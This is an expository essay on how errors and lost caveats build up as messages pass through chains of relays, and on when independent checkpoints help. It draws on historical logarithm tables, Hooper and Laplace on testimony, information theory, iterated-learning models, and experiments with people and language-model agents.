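# How errors build up along chains of relays, and what independent checkpoints are worth

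## Relays, checkpoints and independent errors

A message often reaches its reader through a series of intermediaries. For example, an officer writes a report, a district office condenses it, a translator puts it into another language, and an analyst copies one number from it into a table. Each of them can damage the message, and those who come later usually pass the damage on because they have no other source. The usual remedy is to have somebody check. The value of a check depends on what the checker can see, what happens after the checker objects, and whether the checker tends to go wrong on the same items as the earlier intermediaries.

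### A figure and ten relays

Suppose a field officer reports that 340 households in a district have lost their water supply. The figure passes through ten *relays* before it reaches the ministry that will send the tankers. A relay is a person or machine that receives a message and passes on its own version of it. Together the relays form a *chain*, in which each sees only what the one before it passed on, not the officer's notes. Each relay's *error rate*, the probability that it alters a figure it received intact, is 5 per cent. The chain also has a *checkpoint*, where someone tests the message and then passes it, corrects it or sends it back. This checker catches 70 per cent of wrong figures.

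These numbers are illustrative. They assume that all ten relays have the same error rate, that an error by one doesn't affect the chance of an error by the next, and that a wrong figure never becomes right again by chance. These assumptions make the share of figures that survives easy to calculate, but real chains can break any of them.

A relay can damage a message by loss, by alteration or by addition. If the district office writes "hundreds of households", the exact number is lost. If a typist turns 340 into 430, the ministry gets the wrong number. If an analyst writes that the households lost their water in a flood, and the officer never mentioned a flood, the message has gained a claim with no source. The 5 per cent in the example covers alteration only. Loss can be harder to notice than alteration, because an altered figure may look odd (more households than the district contains, say),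 while nothing in the text shows that a qualifier is missing.

Errors are also easier to find when a relay copies the message than when it transforms it by summarising, translating or computing. A copy should match its original character for character, so anyone who has both can find the damage by comparing them. Looking for an exact match doesn't work for a transformed message, because a summary should leave things out and a total needn't resemble the figures that went into it.

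An error in the printed logarithm tables that surveyors and navigators needed for their calculations changed form as later compilers copied it. *The calculating engine*, an unsigned article about Charles Babbage's calculating machine in the *Edinburgh Review* of July 1834, traces the error to tables that Vlacq published at Gouda in 1628. Two pieces of type, an 8 and a 4, had apparently come loose during printing, and the pressmen put each back in the other's place. A logarithm that should have ended in 35475 therefore ended in 35875. Later compilers kept only seven decimal places, so they dropped the last three digits and rounded. The true ending rounds to 35, but the misprinted one rounds to 36. The misplaced 8 disappeared, but at least sixteen sets of tables had the wrong seventh digit even though their compilers had rounded correctly.

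A computation can also shrink an error. In the *Opus Palatinum*, a collection of trigonometric tables from 1596, the last nine digits of the first cotangent were wrong, but the method of computing the entries shrank the error until it vanished on the eighty-sixth page.

### Catching an error and correcting it

A checker that catches 70 per cent of wrong messages passes the other 30 per cent as right, and that share is its *false-accept rate*. Its *false-reject rate* is the share of right messages that it refuses. Both terms are standard in biometrics. In the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, *false accept rate (FAR)* covers false claims of identity that a system confirms, and *false reject rate* covers truthful claims that it denies. A catch rate doesn't measure false rejects, so a checker who refused every message would still have a catch rate of 100 per cent.

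Of 1,000 figures that have passed through one relay, about 50 are wrong. The checker stops 35 of these and lets 15 through. If it also refuses 2 per cent of the 950 right figures, that adds 19 refusals, so over a third of all refusals are mistakes. The checker accepts the other 946 figures, of which 15, or about 1.6 per cent, are wrong. This percentage is easy to confuse with the false-accept rate, which is the share of wrong figures that the checker accepts, here 30 per cent. Unlike the false-accept rate, the 1.6 per cent changes with the quality of the incoming figures even if the checker stays the same.

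*Detection* stops a wrong figure, but restoring the original 340 requires *correction*, which is harder. Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, came to this distinction through two computers built by Bell Telephone Laboratories. They had 8,900 electromechanical switches between them, and two or three failed each day. Self-checking circuits caught these failures, so they introduced no undetected errors, but computations frequently halted when the machines ran unattended over nights and weekends.

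Hamming's simplest code shows why detecting an error takes fewer check digits than locating it. The sender adds one binary digit to a string so that the number of 1s is even. If one digit flips on the way, the count becomes odd, and the receiver knows there is an error but not which digit is wrong. If two digits flip, the count is even again and the receiver accepts the faulty string, which is a false accept. Locating a single faulty digit takes more check digits, three for every four message digits in Hamming's worked example.

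Even a perfect alarm doesn't correct an error unless someone acts on it. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, imagines a thermometer connected to a separately calibrated monitor, which raises a correct alert when the thermometer drifts, and people who ignore every alert. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) reports a similar case in a real chain of AI agents built on language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. Without any check, 60.7 per cent of the agents' fabricated statements survived, compared with 58.4 per cent when the numbers were checked automatically after the last agent. This is weak evidence about the quality of the check, because no agent came after it to receive a correction, and the result follows almost entirely from that design.

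Corrections can also do harm. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, a software vendor's study of its own product, separates four rates:

- *c*, the probability that the checker flags a true error;
- *r*, the probability that the repair of a flagged error succeeds;
- *f*, the probability that the checker flags something correct;
- *b*, the probability that the needless repair then breaks it.

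If *p* is the share of steps that are right before the check, the check helps only when (1 − *p*)*cr* is greater than *pfb*. In the running example after one relay, *p* is 0.95 and *c* is 0.7. If three repairs in four succeed (*r* = 0.75), the left side is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.026. That repair rate is about what the vendor measured for its spreadsheet checks, although the evidence is thin because those checks rescued only six tasks. With a false-reject rate (*f*) of 2 per cent, and half of the needless repairs doing damage (*b* = 0.5), the right side is about 0.01 and the check is worth having. At a false-reject rate of 6 per cent, the right side is just over 0.028 and the check does more harm than good. Such a small false-reject rate can do this because right figures outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one.

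Something similar happened in the *Nautical Almanac*. The volume for 1832 listed nineteen corrections to Taylor's logarithm tables. The list contained an error, which the volume for 1833 corrected. According to the *Edinburgh Review* article, that correction contained a new and larger error, which called for a third notice.

### Separate work and independent errors

How much a second checker helps depends on which wrong figures it misses. If the first checker misses 30 per cent of wrong figures, it passes 300 out of 1,000. If the second misses 30 per cent of those 300, 90 get past both. If the second misses the same 300, they all still get through, and the ministry has paid for a second checker without gaining any protection.

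Two parties make *independent errors* when, given the truth, a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. The condition "given the truth" matters because two competent checkers will agree most of the time just by both being right, which doesn't show dependence. To test for dependence, we can take messages known to be wrong and see whether the second checker passes a larger share of those the first passed than of those the first stopped. The same idea applies to a checker and the party whose work it checks. Reynolds proposes counting how often the checker repeats the producer's error when the producer is wrong, and how often it interferes with correct work.

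Separate offices, rules against conferring and secret ballots don't prevent errors that come from a shared source, though people tend to cite such procedures as evidence of independence. Suppose two clerks work out the same distance from a surveyor's angles without ever speaking to each other. If both look up the same logarithm in the same misprinted table, they will get the same wrong distance, and a supervisor who compares their sheets will find that they agree.

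When the national survey of Ireland needed accurate logarithms, a comparison of existing tables turned up six errors common to several apparently independent sets. *Notice respecting some errors common to many tables of logarithms* is the printed version of Babbage's report on such shared errors to the Astronomical Society in March 1827. Thirteen sets published in London between 1633 and 1822 had all six errors, as did six sets from continental cities and one in Chinese characters that bore no indication of being a copy. Vlacq's tables of 1628 were the earliest to contain them. For nearly two centuries, anyone who checked one of these tables against another would have found the same errors in both, so the comparison would have seemed to confirm them.

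People can make the same error without copying each other. For the Astronomical Society's catalogue of stars, two people computed the positions separately. Their results for the star χ Cephei agreed in every figure and were wrong. Stratford, who examined the catalogue with great care, missed the error. Baily suspected it because of a discrepancy elsewhere, recomputed the position, and got the same wrong number. He noticed the slip only when he went over the work again.

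Here the common factor seems to have been something in the calculation that made one particular mistake easy to make, and the same thing happens in programming. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same anti-missile program from one specification, with instructions not to discuss it. They then ran the programs on a million test cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases, but this happened in 1,255. Part of the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. Knight and Leveson attributed that fault to a poor grasp of geometry, not to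 the specification.

*Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains how common causes can correlate people's errors even when they don't influence one another. Jurors who vote by secret ballot, for example, still share evidence, concepts and methods, and perhaps even a hot or noisy room, each of which can make their errors correlated.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, assume that the truth affects the jurors' votes only through the evidence they share. Each juror may misread the evidence in their own way, so their errors are independent given the evidence, but not given the truth alone. Someone who knows that the defendant is guilty, and who hears ten jurors say "not guilty", will infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to say the same. Enlarging the jury cancels out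 only the individual misreadings, so the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence points the right way, rather than certainty. Similarly, adding a third clerk guards against slips in arithmetic but not against the misprint in the table that all the clerks use.

A single false-accept rate can hide this problem because it is an average. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a mathematical treatment of automated checkers, lets the rate vary from item to item. An average of 30 per cent may mean that the checker has a 30 per cent chance of missing any wrong figure, in which case a second look by the same checker is useful. Or it may mean that the checker always catches seven wrong figures in ten and misses the other three however often it looks. Those three belong to a *blind spot*, a kind of error that the checker never catches. A test that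 gives the checker one look at each item can't distinguish the two cases.

Language models now produce code, documents and analyses faster than people can review them. Song (2026) notes in *When Does a Second Model Help?* that language models increasingly do the reviewing too. The same model may therefore write a message, relay it and check it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that they accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even in a fresh context with no indication of where the answers came from.

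Anyone designing or judging a chain first needs to calculate how much of a message survives a given number of relays. Finding out what people and language models lose when they pass a message on takes observation. The next questions are what it takes to correct an error, where to place checkpoints and how many to use. The designer then has to measure whether the checkers share the same errors, find out whether checks by copies of the same model help, and look for ways to make checks more independent. The last step is to decide how far the evidence supports any of these answers.

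## Calculating how much of a message survives

People first worked out the arithmetic of chains to judge old stories. In 1699 the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society printed an unsigned essay, *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, by George Hooper, later Bishop of Bath and Wells. The clergyman Edmund Gibson sent it in with a covering note (*Letter 0601* in Hans Sloane's correspondence), in which he worried that a recent article in the same journal helped "Deists and Atheists".

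### Hooper's two rules

Hooper measured trust in money. If he has five-sixths of full confidence in a reporter who tells him he has gained £1,200, the news is worth £1,000 to him. If he hears it instead from a second, equally credible reporter who has the story only from the first, his confidence falls to five-sixths of five-sixths, because credibilities multiply along a chain.

The same arithmetic gives the present value of a future payment. At 6 per cent interest, a sum due in twelve years is worth about half as much today. Likewise, a story loses about half its credibility after passing through twelve reporters who each deserve 100/106 of certainty, since (100/106)^12 is 0.497. If each reporter deserves 100/101, credibility falls to half at the 70th reporter, as Hooper wrote. For 1000/1001 he gave the 695th, but the correct figure is the 694th.

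His other rule, for witnesses who report separately on the same event, was to multiply their chances of error. Two witnesses who each give 5/6 of full certainty leave a doubt of 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/36, so together they give 35/36. Three give 215/216. He also thought that twenty witnesses who each gave half of full certainty would together give odds of over two million to one, but by his own rule the odds are about one million to one.

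The rule itself has a worse problem. Suppose two independent witnesses answer 36 yes/no questions, and each is right five times in six. On average both are right 25 times, both are wrong once, and they contradict each other ten times. Hooper's 35/36 includes the ten contradictions. Once the witnesses have agreed, those cases are out, and the chance that they are right is 25/26. This is the rule that Laplace, in *On the Probability of Testimonies*, a chapter of his treatise on probability (third edition, 1820), derived for *r* equally reliable witnesses who agree on a yes/no question:

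p^r / (p^r + (1 − p)^r)

If *p* is one half, the result is one half however many witnesses agree. So for a yes/no question, ten separate lines of tradition, each decayed to a half, restore none of the lost certainty, although Hooper had argued that together they would restore it to 1023/1024.

Agreement between witnesses is much stronger evidence when there are many possible answers, because independent errors rarely land on the same wrong one. If two witnesses who are each right half the time independently name the same ticket from an urn of 1,000, Laplace's formula gives a 99.9 per cent probability that they are right. He added that this probability falls sharply if the witnesses could have heard each other.

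### The product rule

In his popular book *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace considered a story passed through twenty witnesses, each reliable nine times in ten. Multiplying their reliabilities gives a probability of less than one eighth that the story is still right (0.9^20 is 0.122). He thought historians had paid too little attention to this loss, which he compared to looking at an object through more and more panes of glass.

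For the figure of 340 households, with ten relays that each corrupt 5 per cent of the figures they receive intact, the calculation is

0.95^10 = 0.599

So about 599 figures in 1,000 reach the ministry intact. The share falls below half at the fourteenth relay. For 95 per cent of figures to arrive intact after ten relays, each relay could corrupt only about one in 200.

An error rate has to refer to a definite unit. If the officer's report contains twenty figures, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of damage at each relay, only 36 per cent of reports get past the first relay with all twenty intact. Hooper considered the reverse problem. If a reporter gives 5/6 of certainty for a story with six equally important particulars, the chance that any one of them is right is 35/36, because a failure would probably fall on one of the others. (He assumed that only one would fail.)

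The product rule also assumes that a wrong figure never becomes right by chance. Laplace dropped this assumption. In his chain, a report is right if the previous witness had it right and the new one repeats it, or if the previous witness had it wrong and the new one, misreporting in turn, happens to pick the true answer. With *n* equally likely answers and *r* witnesses of reliability *p*, the probability of a right report is

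1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × ((np − 1)/(n − 1))^r

If there are 1,000 possible figures and each of ten relays is correct with probability 0.95, later errors that happen to restore the original figure add less than one right figure in ten thousand to the product rule's answer. With only two possible answers, they add a substantial amount.

### Yes/no messages

Suppose the officer also reports whether the road into the district is open, and each relay reverses the answer with probability *p* = 0.05. Two reversals cancel, so the final answer is correct whenever the number of reversals is even.

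Let *R* be the probability that the answer is right at some point in the chain. After one more relay it is right with probability *R*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *R*)*p*. Subtracting one half from this leaves (1 − 2*p*)(*R* − ½), so each relay multiplies the lead over one half by 1 − 2*p*. The lead starts at one half, because the officer's own answer is right. After *n* relays the probability of a right answer is therefore

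(1 + (1 − 2p)^n) / 2

For ten relays this is (1 + 0.9^10)/2, or 67 per cent. About 60 percentage points of this come from answers that no relay reversed, and the other 7 or 8 from answers that were reversed and later reversed back.

As the chain grows, (1 − 2*p*)^*n* shrinks towards zero and the probability of a correct answer approaches one half. At one half, the last relay is as likely to report "open" when the road is closed as when it is open, so the ministry would do as well by tossing a coin. After fifty relays the answer is right 50.3 per cent of the time.

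When a chain is right 67 per cent of the time, the credibility of a particular report also depends on how common the reported event is. If roads are closed one time in ten, then out of 1,000 reports the ministry will receive about 67 correct reports of a closed road and 293 false ones, so only 19 per cent of its "closed" reports are true. Laplace made the same point with an urn of 999 black balls and one white. If a witness who is right nine times in ten says that the white ball was drawn, the probability that it was is 9/1008.

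This doesn't apply to every improbable report, though. Any particular ticket in a fair lottery is unlikely to win, but McGrew points out in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that an outcome that is improbable only because it is so specific doesn't make a witness who reports it less credible. The figure of 340 households is like the lottery ticket, as long as wrong figures scatter widely, while the closed road is like the white ball.

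### How much information is left

Counting right answers makes the yes/no chain look better than the numerical one, 67 per cent against 60. But a coin would score 50 per cent on the road and guesswork would almost never produce the number of households. *Mutual information* is a fairer measure. It is the uncertainty about the original, *X*, before seeing the received message, *Y*, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

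I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where *H* stands for uncertainty in bits. The true answer to a yes/no question is worth one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand.

Now let *X* be the officer's answer, *Y* the version that reaches a relay, and *Z* the version that this relay passes on. If *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, as it does in a chain, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

This is the *data processing inequality*. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) compares it to a one-way conservation law, because processing can destroy information but can't create it. Unless the seventh relay has another source, its message can't contain more information about the road than the sixth relay's did, however capable the seventh relay is. Repairing an error requires another source or redundant content that survived the earlier relays.

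*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies the inequality to teams of language models. A summary that one agent writes for another can't contain more information about the right answer than the full context did, so an ideal reader would do at least as well with the full context as with the summary. Real models aren't ideal readers, so a good summary may still help one that handles long texts badly.

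The inequality alone allows for no loss at all. A stronger form puts a number on the loss. For a relay that reverses yes/no answers with probability *p*,

I(X;Z) ≤ (1 − 2p)² × I(X;Y)

*Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) traces this constant to 1976 work by Ahlswede and Gács. At *p* = 0.05 the constant is 0.81, so at most 0.81^10 of a bit, or about 12 per cent, gets through ten relays.

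The exact amount is about 9 per cent. Ten relays in a row act like one relay that reverses the answer with probability *e* = 0.326. Such a relay carries 1 − h(*e*) bits, where h(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*). The bound is higher because a relay passes on the full 81 per cent only when the signal it receives is already very weak. The first relay, which receives a clean answer, passes on 71 per cent of a bit.

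| Relays | Number intact | Yes/no answer right | Information left, upper bound | Information left, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 81.0% | 71.4% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 79.5% | 34.9% | 26.9% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 67.4% | 12.2% | 9.0% |
| 20 | 35.8% | 56.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |

(The last two columns refer to the yes/no answer.)

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) derives the same kind of decay for language-model agents that vote yes or no, and concludes that a chain helps only if its intermediate steps add new evidence. Liu, Ma and Tafazolli (2026), in *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components*, studied receivers built from faulty parts. They found that when later stages see only what the previous one handed over, each hand-off adds a further limit on what gets through. These extra limits disappear if later stages can still see the raw signal. In the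 running example, giving later stages that access would mean attaching the officer's original note to every version.

### Unequal relays and linked errors

The product rule works even when relays differ in quality, as long as the ministry multiplies the ten individual survival rates rather than using their average. If nine relays each corrupt 1 per cent of figures and one corrupts 41 per cent, the average corruption rate is 5 per cent. Using that average gives a survival rate of 60 per cent, but only 54 per cent of figures actually survive.

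Differences between messages have the opposite effect. Suppose that half the figures are easy and half are hard, and that each relay corrupts none of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones. A single relay still corrupts 5 per cent on average. After ten relays, all the easy figures and 35 per cent of the hard ones are intact, which makes 67 per cent overall, because the errors repeatedly fall on the same figures. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) shows more generally that, in chains of language models under attack, a run without any error is at least as likely as the independent calculation implies if errors tend to occur together. The usual formula for the chance of failure, 1 − (1 − *V*)^*d* for *d* agents with error probability *V*, is then only an upper bound.

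One error can also make the next more likely. A relay that receives a garbled place name may "correct" the population to match it. Suppose each relay makes an error in 5 per cent of intact messages but in 20 per cent of damaged ones. The share that arrives intact is still 60 per cent, because later errors affect only messages that are already damaged. But 1,000 messages now pick up about 800 errors instead of 500, all in the same 401 messages. Someone who measured errors across the whole chain would find an average rate of 8 per cent per relay, put it into the product rule, and predict that only 44 per cent of messages survive. They would overestimate how many messages are damaged and underestimate how many errors the damaged ones contain on average.

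How often this happens in practice is a separate question. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) assumes, without measuring it, that small deviations grow from one agent to the next, and likens this to chaos theory. The cotangents of the *Opus Palatinum* are a counterexample from human computing, because the error in them shrank until it vanished.

### Errors that lean one way

The yes/no formula assumes that relays turn "open" into "closed" as often as the reverse. Suppose instead that they turn "closed" into "open" 8 per cent of the time, perhaps because the road is usually open, and "open" into "closed" 2 per cent of the time. The average error rate is still 5 per cent if both answers are equally common. After ten relays, 87 per cent of "open" reports arrive correctly, but only 48 per cent of "closed" reports do, so when the road is closed, the ministry would send tankers down it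 more often than not. The average for the two kinds of report is 67 per cent, as before.

In the long run, the share of "open" reports doesn't depend on the original answer. If *a* is the probability that a relay turns "closed" into "open" and *b* the probability of the reverse, the share approaches *a*/(*a* + *b*), which here is 80 per cent rather than 50. Each relay multiplies the distance from that limit by 1 − *a* − *b*. These formulas come from the two-language example in Griffiths and Kalish (2007), *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*.

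Errors that lean toward one value matter for numbers too. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace considers a witness who reports that number 79 was drawn from an urn of a thousand numbers, and who misreports one draw in ten. If the false reports are spread evenly over all the wrong numbers, the report has a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the witness has an interest in number 79 and names it in a ninth of his false reports, the chance drops to 9/120, or 7.5 per cent. A relay that falls back on last month's figure or a round number creates the same problem without intending to deceive.

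### Drift towards what the relays expect

A relay often has to use its expectations to work out what an unclear message meant. Griffiths and Kalish analysed what happens when every relay in a chain does this, using language learning as their example. Each learner hears sentences from the previous learner, infers which language produced them, and then produces sentences for the next. The learners are *Bayesian*, which means that they start with a probability for each possible language, their *prior*, and revise it in proportion to how well that language explains what they heard. The revised probabilities are the *posterior*. Griffiths and Kalish proved that if every learner has the same prior and picks a language at random according to the posterior, the probability that a learner far down the chain holds a given language converges to that language's prior probability, whatever language the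 first learner had.

In the road report example, each relay phones the next on a bad line, and the listener hears the wrong word 10 per cent of the time. Every relay knows this and starts out believing that a road is open with probability 80 per cent. A relay that hears "open" then gives "open" a probability of 97 per cent. One that hears "closed" gives "closed" only 69 per cent, because the road could plausibly be open and the word misheard. Each relay picks an answer at random with these probabilities and passes it on.

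If the road is closed, the first relay reports "closed" 63 per cent of the time, the third 32 per cent, and the tenth 20 per cent. If the road is open, the tenth relay also reports "closed" 20 per cent of the time. The tenth relay's report therefore gives almost no information about the road, and mostly reflects what the relays believed before anyone phoned.

An example with 100 relays shows why the process settles at the prior. If 80 believe "open" and 20 believe "closed", their listeners hear "open" 74 times (72 from the first group and 2 from the second) and "closed" 26 times (8 and 18). Of the 74 who hear "open", on average 72 choose "open" and 2 choose "closed". Of the 26 who hear "closed", on average 8 choose "open" and 18 choose "closed", so the split is again 80 to 20. Any other split moves towards this one, because the prior influences the choice at every relay, while the original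 message enters the chain only once.

The result depends on several conditions:

- **Errors must be possible in both directions.** On a perfect line, with two answers that nobody could confuse, the original answer would survive for ever.
- **Relays must sample from their posterior.** If they always choose the likeliest answer, the road example changes completely. On a line with 10 per cent errors each relay believes what it hears, so the prior has no effect and the chain decays to a coin toss. On a line with 25 per cent errors the prior outweighs even a clearly heard "closed", and every relay reports "open" from the first one on.
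- **Relays must share a prior.** Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, in *When extremists win*, used simulations and an experiment to show that a mixed chain doesn't settle at the average of its members' priors. The most biased members have a disproportionate influence. At the extreme, one relay that is certain all roads are open erases the message for everyone after it.
- **Relays must learn only from the relay before them.** Navarro and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners also see the world they are talking about, and there the chain ends closer to what that evidence supports.

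More information at each step slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends. Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013) tested this on 135 people in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information*. Participants learned a relation between two quantities from examples, then produced the examples for the next person. The first person in each chain learned that one quantity falls as the other rises, whereas people tend to expect both to rise together. When each person saw four examples, all five chains switched to the expected relation within ten generations. When each person saw forty, three of the five chains still hadn't switched after eleven generations, whether the forty were all different or were four examples repeated ten times. The results fit the direction the theory predicts, but with five chains per condition they are suggestive at best.

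In a chain of similar relays, expected messages survive and unexpected ones are lost. Ten relays with the same training and habits will distort a surprising report in the same direction at every step, so their errors won't cancel. Copies of one language model could well behave this way. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues that the convergence result carries over to language models if they learn from the text in front of them in a roughly Bayesian way. It is far from certain that they do, or that they meet the sampling condition. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes a method for testing whether a model samples from its beliefs or chooses deterministically. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) found that repeated rewriting sometimes settled into a small set of recurring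 sentences and sometimes kept producing new ones, depending partly on the starting sentence. It is therefore a poor assumption that such chains reach the same limit from every starting message, at least over the lengths they tried.

### Estimating an error rate from a short trial

The simplest way to estimate a relay's error rate is to send messages with known content through it and count the damaged ones. If 5 out of 100 come out wrong, the estimate is 5 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 11.3 per cent. Over ten such relays, between 30 and 85 per cent of messages might arrive intact. With 50 errors in 1,000 messages, that range narrows to 51 to 68 per cent. Sixty messages without an error don't rule out a rate of 5 per cent, because a relay with that rate would pass all sixty intact about one time in 22.

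A trial can also run a few relays in sequence. If 86 per cent of figures survive three relays, the survival rate per relay is the cube root of 0.86, or about 95 per cent.

When nobody knows the true answers, we can estimate how reliable sources are from how often they agree. Laplace did this for courts. If three equally reliable judges decide independently, and half of their verdicts are unanimous, each judge must be right 78.9 per cent of the time. The same calculation works for three relays that each receive the same yes/no message directly from the sender. If the relays share errors, however, they will agree more often and look more reliable than they are.

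Extending any of these estimates to a longer chain is risky, even when the trial was large. In the example with easy and hard figures, a one-relay trial shows 5 per cent errors however many figures it includes. The product rule predicts that 8 per cent of figures survive fifty relays, but 50 per cent actually do, because the easy figures never fail. The trial also tests the relay on clean originals, while the eighth relay in a chain works on text that seven others have altered. That text may be simpler and easier to copy, or garbled and harder to copy.

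The choice of test messages can mislead in the other direction. Take the relays that turn "closed" into "open" 8 per cent of the time and do the reverse 2 per cent of the time. If 95 of 100 test messages say "open", the trial will show an error rate of about 2.3 per cent, and the yes/no formula will predict 81 per cent correct answers after ten relays. But reports that a road is closed will arrive correctly only 48 per cent of the time. A safer trial includes enough "closed" messages to estimate their error rate separately, and sends some of them through all ten relays.

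## What people lose when they pass a message on

An error rate measures how often relays fail, but not which parts of a message they lose. Suppose the officer reports that 340 households have lost their water, that the village head supplied the count, and that the officer thinks it may be too high. A relay who passes on only "340 households have lost their water" has copied the figure correctly, but the ministry can no longer tell that it is doubtful or whom to ask about it.

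Psychologists have studied such losses at least since Frederic Bartlett published *Remembering* in 1932. He used *serial reproduction*, in which one person reads a story and writes it down from memory, the next person does the same with that version, and so on. The stories became shorter, and people dropped unfamiliar details or replaced them with familiar ones. These changes fit the drift towards shared expectations that Griffiths and Kalish later derived mathematically.

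### The claim survives better than its reliability

*Lost in Transmission* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2024) used online experiments with more than 5,000 participants to measure what a single relay loses. In the main experiment, 540 people listened to two spoken forecasts of about a minute each, one about house prices in an unnamed American city and the other about an unnamed retailer's revenue, and then recorded voice messages passing on what they had heard. Another 1,510 people listened to either the originals or these retellings.

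The original forecasts varied in *level*, the rise or fall they predicted, and in *reliability*, how much reason a listener had to trust them. Some recordings conveyed reliability only through a few phrases, such as "definitely" or "possibly", and a statement that the speaker was highly confident or not at all confident. In others, the speaker's fluency, credentials and evidence also varied. Relays were more likely to win $20 the closer their message came to changing listeners' opinions as much as the original did.

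A good paraphrase can preserve the meaning in fewer words, so Graeber and colleagues measured the loss by what listeners believed. People who heard an original forecast of a rise and people who heard one of a fall differed by 1.37 standard deviations in what they thought the speaker had predicted. Among people who heard retellings, the gap was 0.88, so about a third of the information about level was lost (34 per cent in the paper, 36 from the gaps as printed). The gap in perceived reliability between strong and weak forecasts shrank from 1.18 to 0.12 standard deviations, a loss of about 90 per cent (91 in the paper).

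Listeners' expectations about house prices and revenue shifted accordingly. In the original recordings, a reliable forecast moved those expectations about twice as far as an unreliable one, but after one retelling both moved them equally. Reliable forecasts had lost about half their influence, while unreliable ones had kept nearly all of theirs. Listeners knew they were hearing a retelling, but on average they trusted it no less, underrating the reliable forecasts and overrating the unreliable ones. In the same way, a careful count and a rough guess could look much alike by the time they reached the ministry.

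Between 87 and 95 per cent of retellings mentioned the level, depending on who coded them, but only 30 to 45 per cent contained anything about reliability. Lack of room doesn't explain the omission, since longer retellings did no better because people used the extra words for more of the forecaster's arguments. Even when all the coders agreed that a retelling said something about reliability, 71 per cent of that information didn't reach the listener.

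Adding figures to the forecasts did not reduce the loss of reliability information, which stayed at 89 per cent in the 2025 revision of *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*. The forecasts in that version gave figures such as a fall of about 8 per cent, with either 10 or 90 per cent confidence. About 45 per cent of relays passed on the forecast figure and 25 per cent the confidence figure. The loss of level information fell to about 13 per cent, although this estimate is rough, with a standard error of nearly 16 points.

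### Why relays leave it out

Graeber and colleagues found little evidence that people drop reliability because they think it unimportant, find it hard to convey, or have forgotten it. Relays thought that passing on reliability was about as likely to earn them the bonus as passing on the level. When 97 people could choose which of the two would determine their pay, 62 per cent chose reliability. When asked about the forecasts afterwards, relays distinguished reliable from unreliable ones as well as people who had just heard the originals did.

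The remaining explanation is that people don't think of reliability while they are busy retelling. To test it, the researchers made 244 relays tick a box before each recording to confirm that they had to pass on both level and reliability, and put a reminder in large red type on the recording page. These relays lost 39 per cent of the reliability information, compared with 65 per cent among relays whose pay depended equally on both but who got neither prompt. However, they lost 53 per cent of the level information, which is the forecast itself, compared with 40 per cent without the prompts, possibly because talking about reliability crowded it out. It is therefore worth measuring how a prompt for one part of a message affects the rest.

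People rarely give such a prompt in everyday conversation. In 1,251 recordings of British conversations, a language model identified 19,863 questions about things the other person could know only secondhand. Only two of them asked how certain or reliable the information was. When a question contained a marker of certainty or doubt, the answer was about ten percentage points more likely to contain one too. This is only a correlation, but it agrees with the experiment. Asking "how sure were they?" also takes almost no effort.

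People may also forget how reliable a claim was said to be, because speakers express reliability in stock phrases. "Maybe" and "I'm quite sure" could appear in any message, unlike an argument about building permits. In the same recordings, expressions of reliability were about 40 per cent more similar to one another than statements of fact were, which could make the right one harder to recall.

Written reports can lose their caveats too. Graeber and colleagues cite a RAND retrospective on the 2002 US intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The retrospective found that the executive summary left out qualifiers from the full report, and that people treated the conclusions as more definite the further the draft moved up the chain of command.

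### What happens over ten relays

The forecast experiments had only one relay. If a second relay lost the same fractions as the first, about 44 per cent of the information about level would remain, and less than 1 per cent of the information about reliability. Real chains may not lose information so evenly.

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier followed messages through 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read media articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a common antibacterial agent, and discussed them with a second person, who talked to a third, and so on. The researchers identified 61 separate items of information across all the conversations.

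In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 items. Thirteen of them reached the next position and three reached the end, all distorted. People added seven new items along the way, two of which reached the end. Across all the chains, items were most likely to disappear at the first two positions. After that, each remaining item had about a 20 per cent chance of being lost at each relay, which would remove about half of them over three relays. A designer who tested only the first relay would overestimate the later losses.

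Moussaïd and colleagues found no significant difference in how fast different kinds of content disappeared. With only 15 chains, they could easily have missed a moderate difference, but their result is a reason not to assume that content is lost in a fixed order. The evidence that people drop information about a claim's reliability before they drop the claim itself comes mainly from the forecast experiments.

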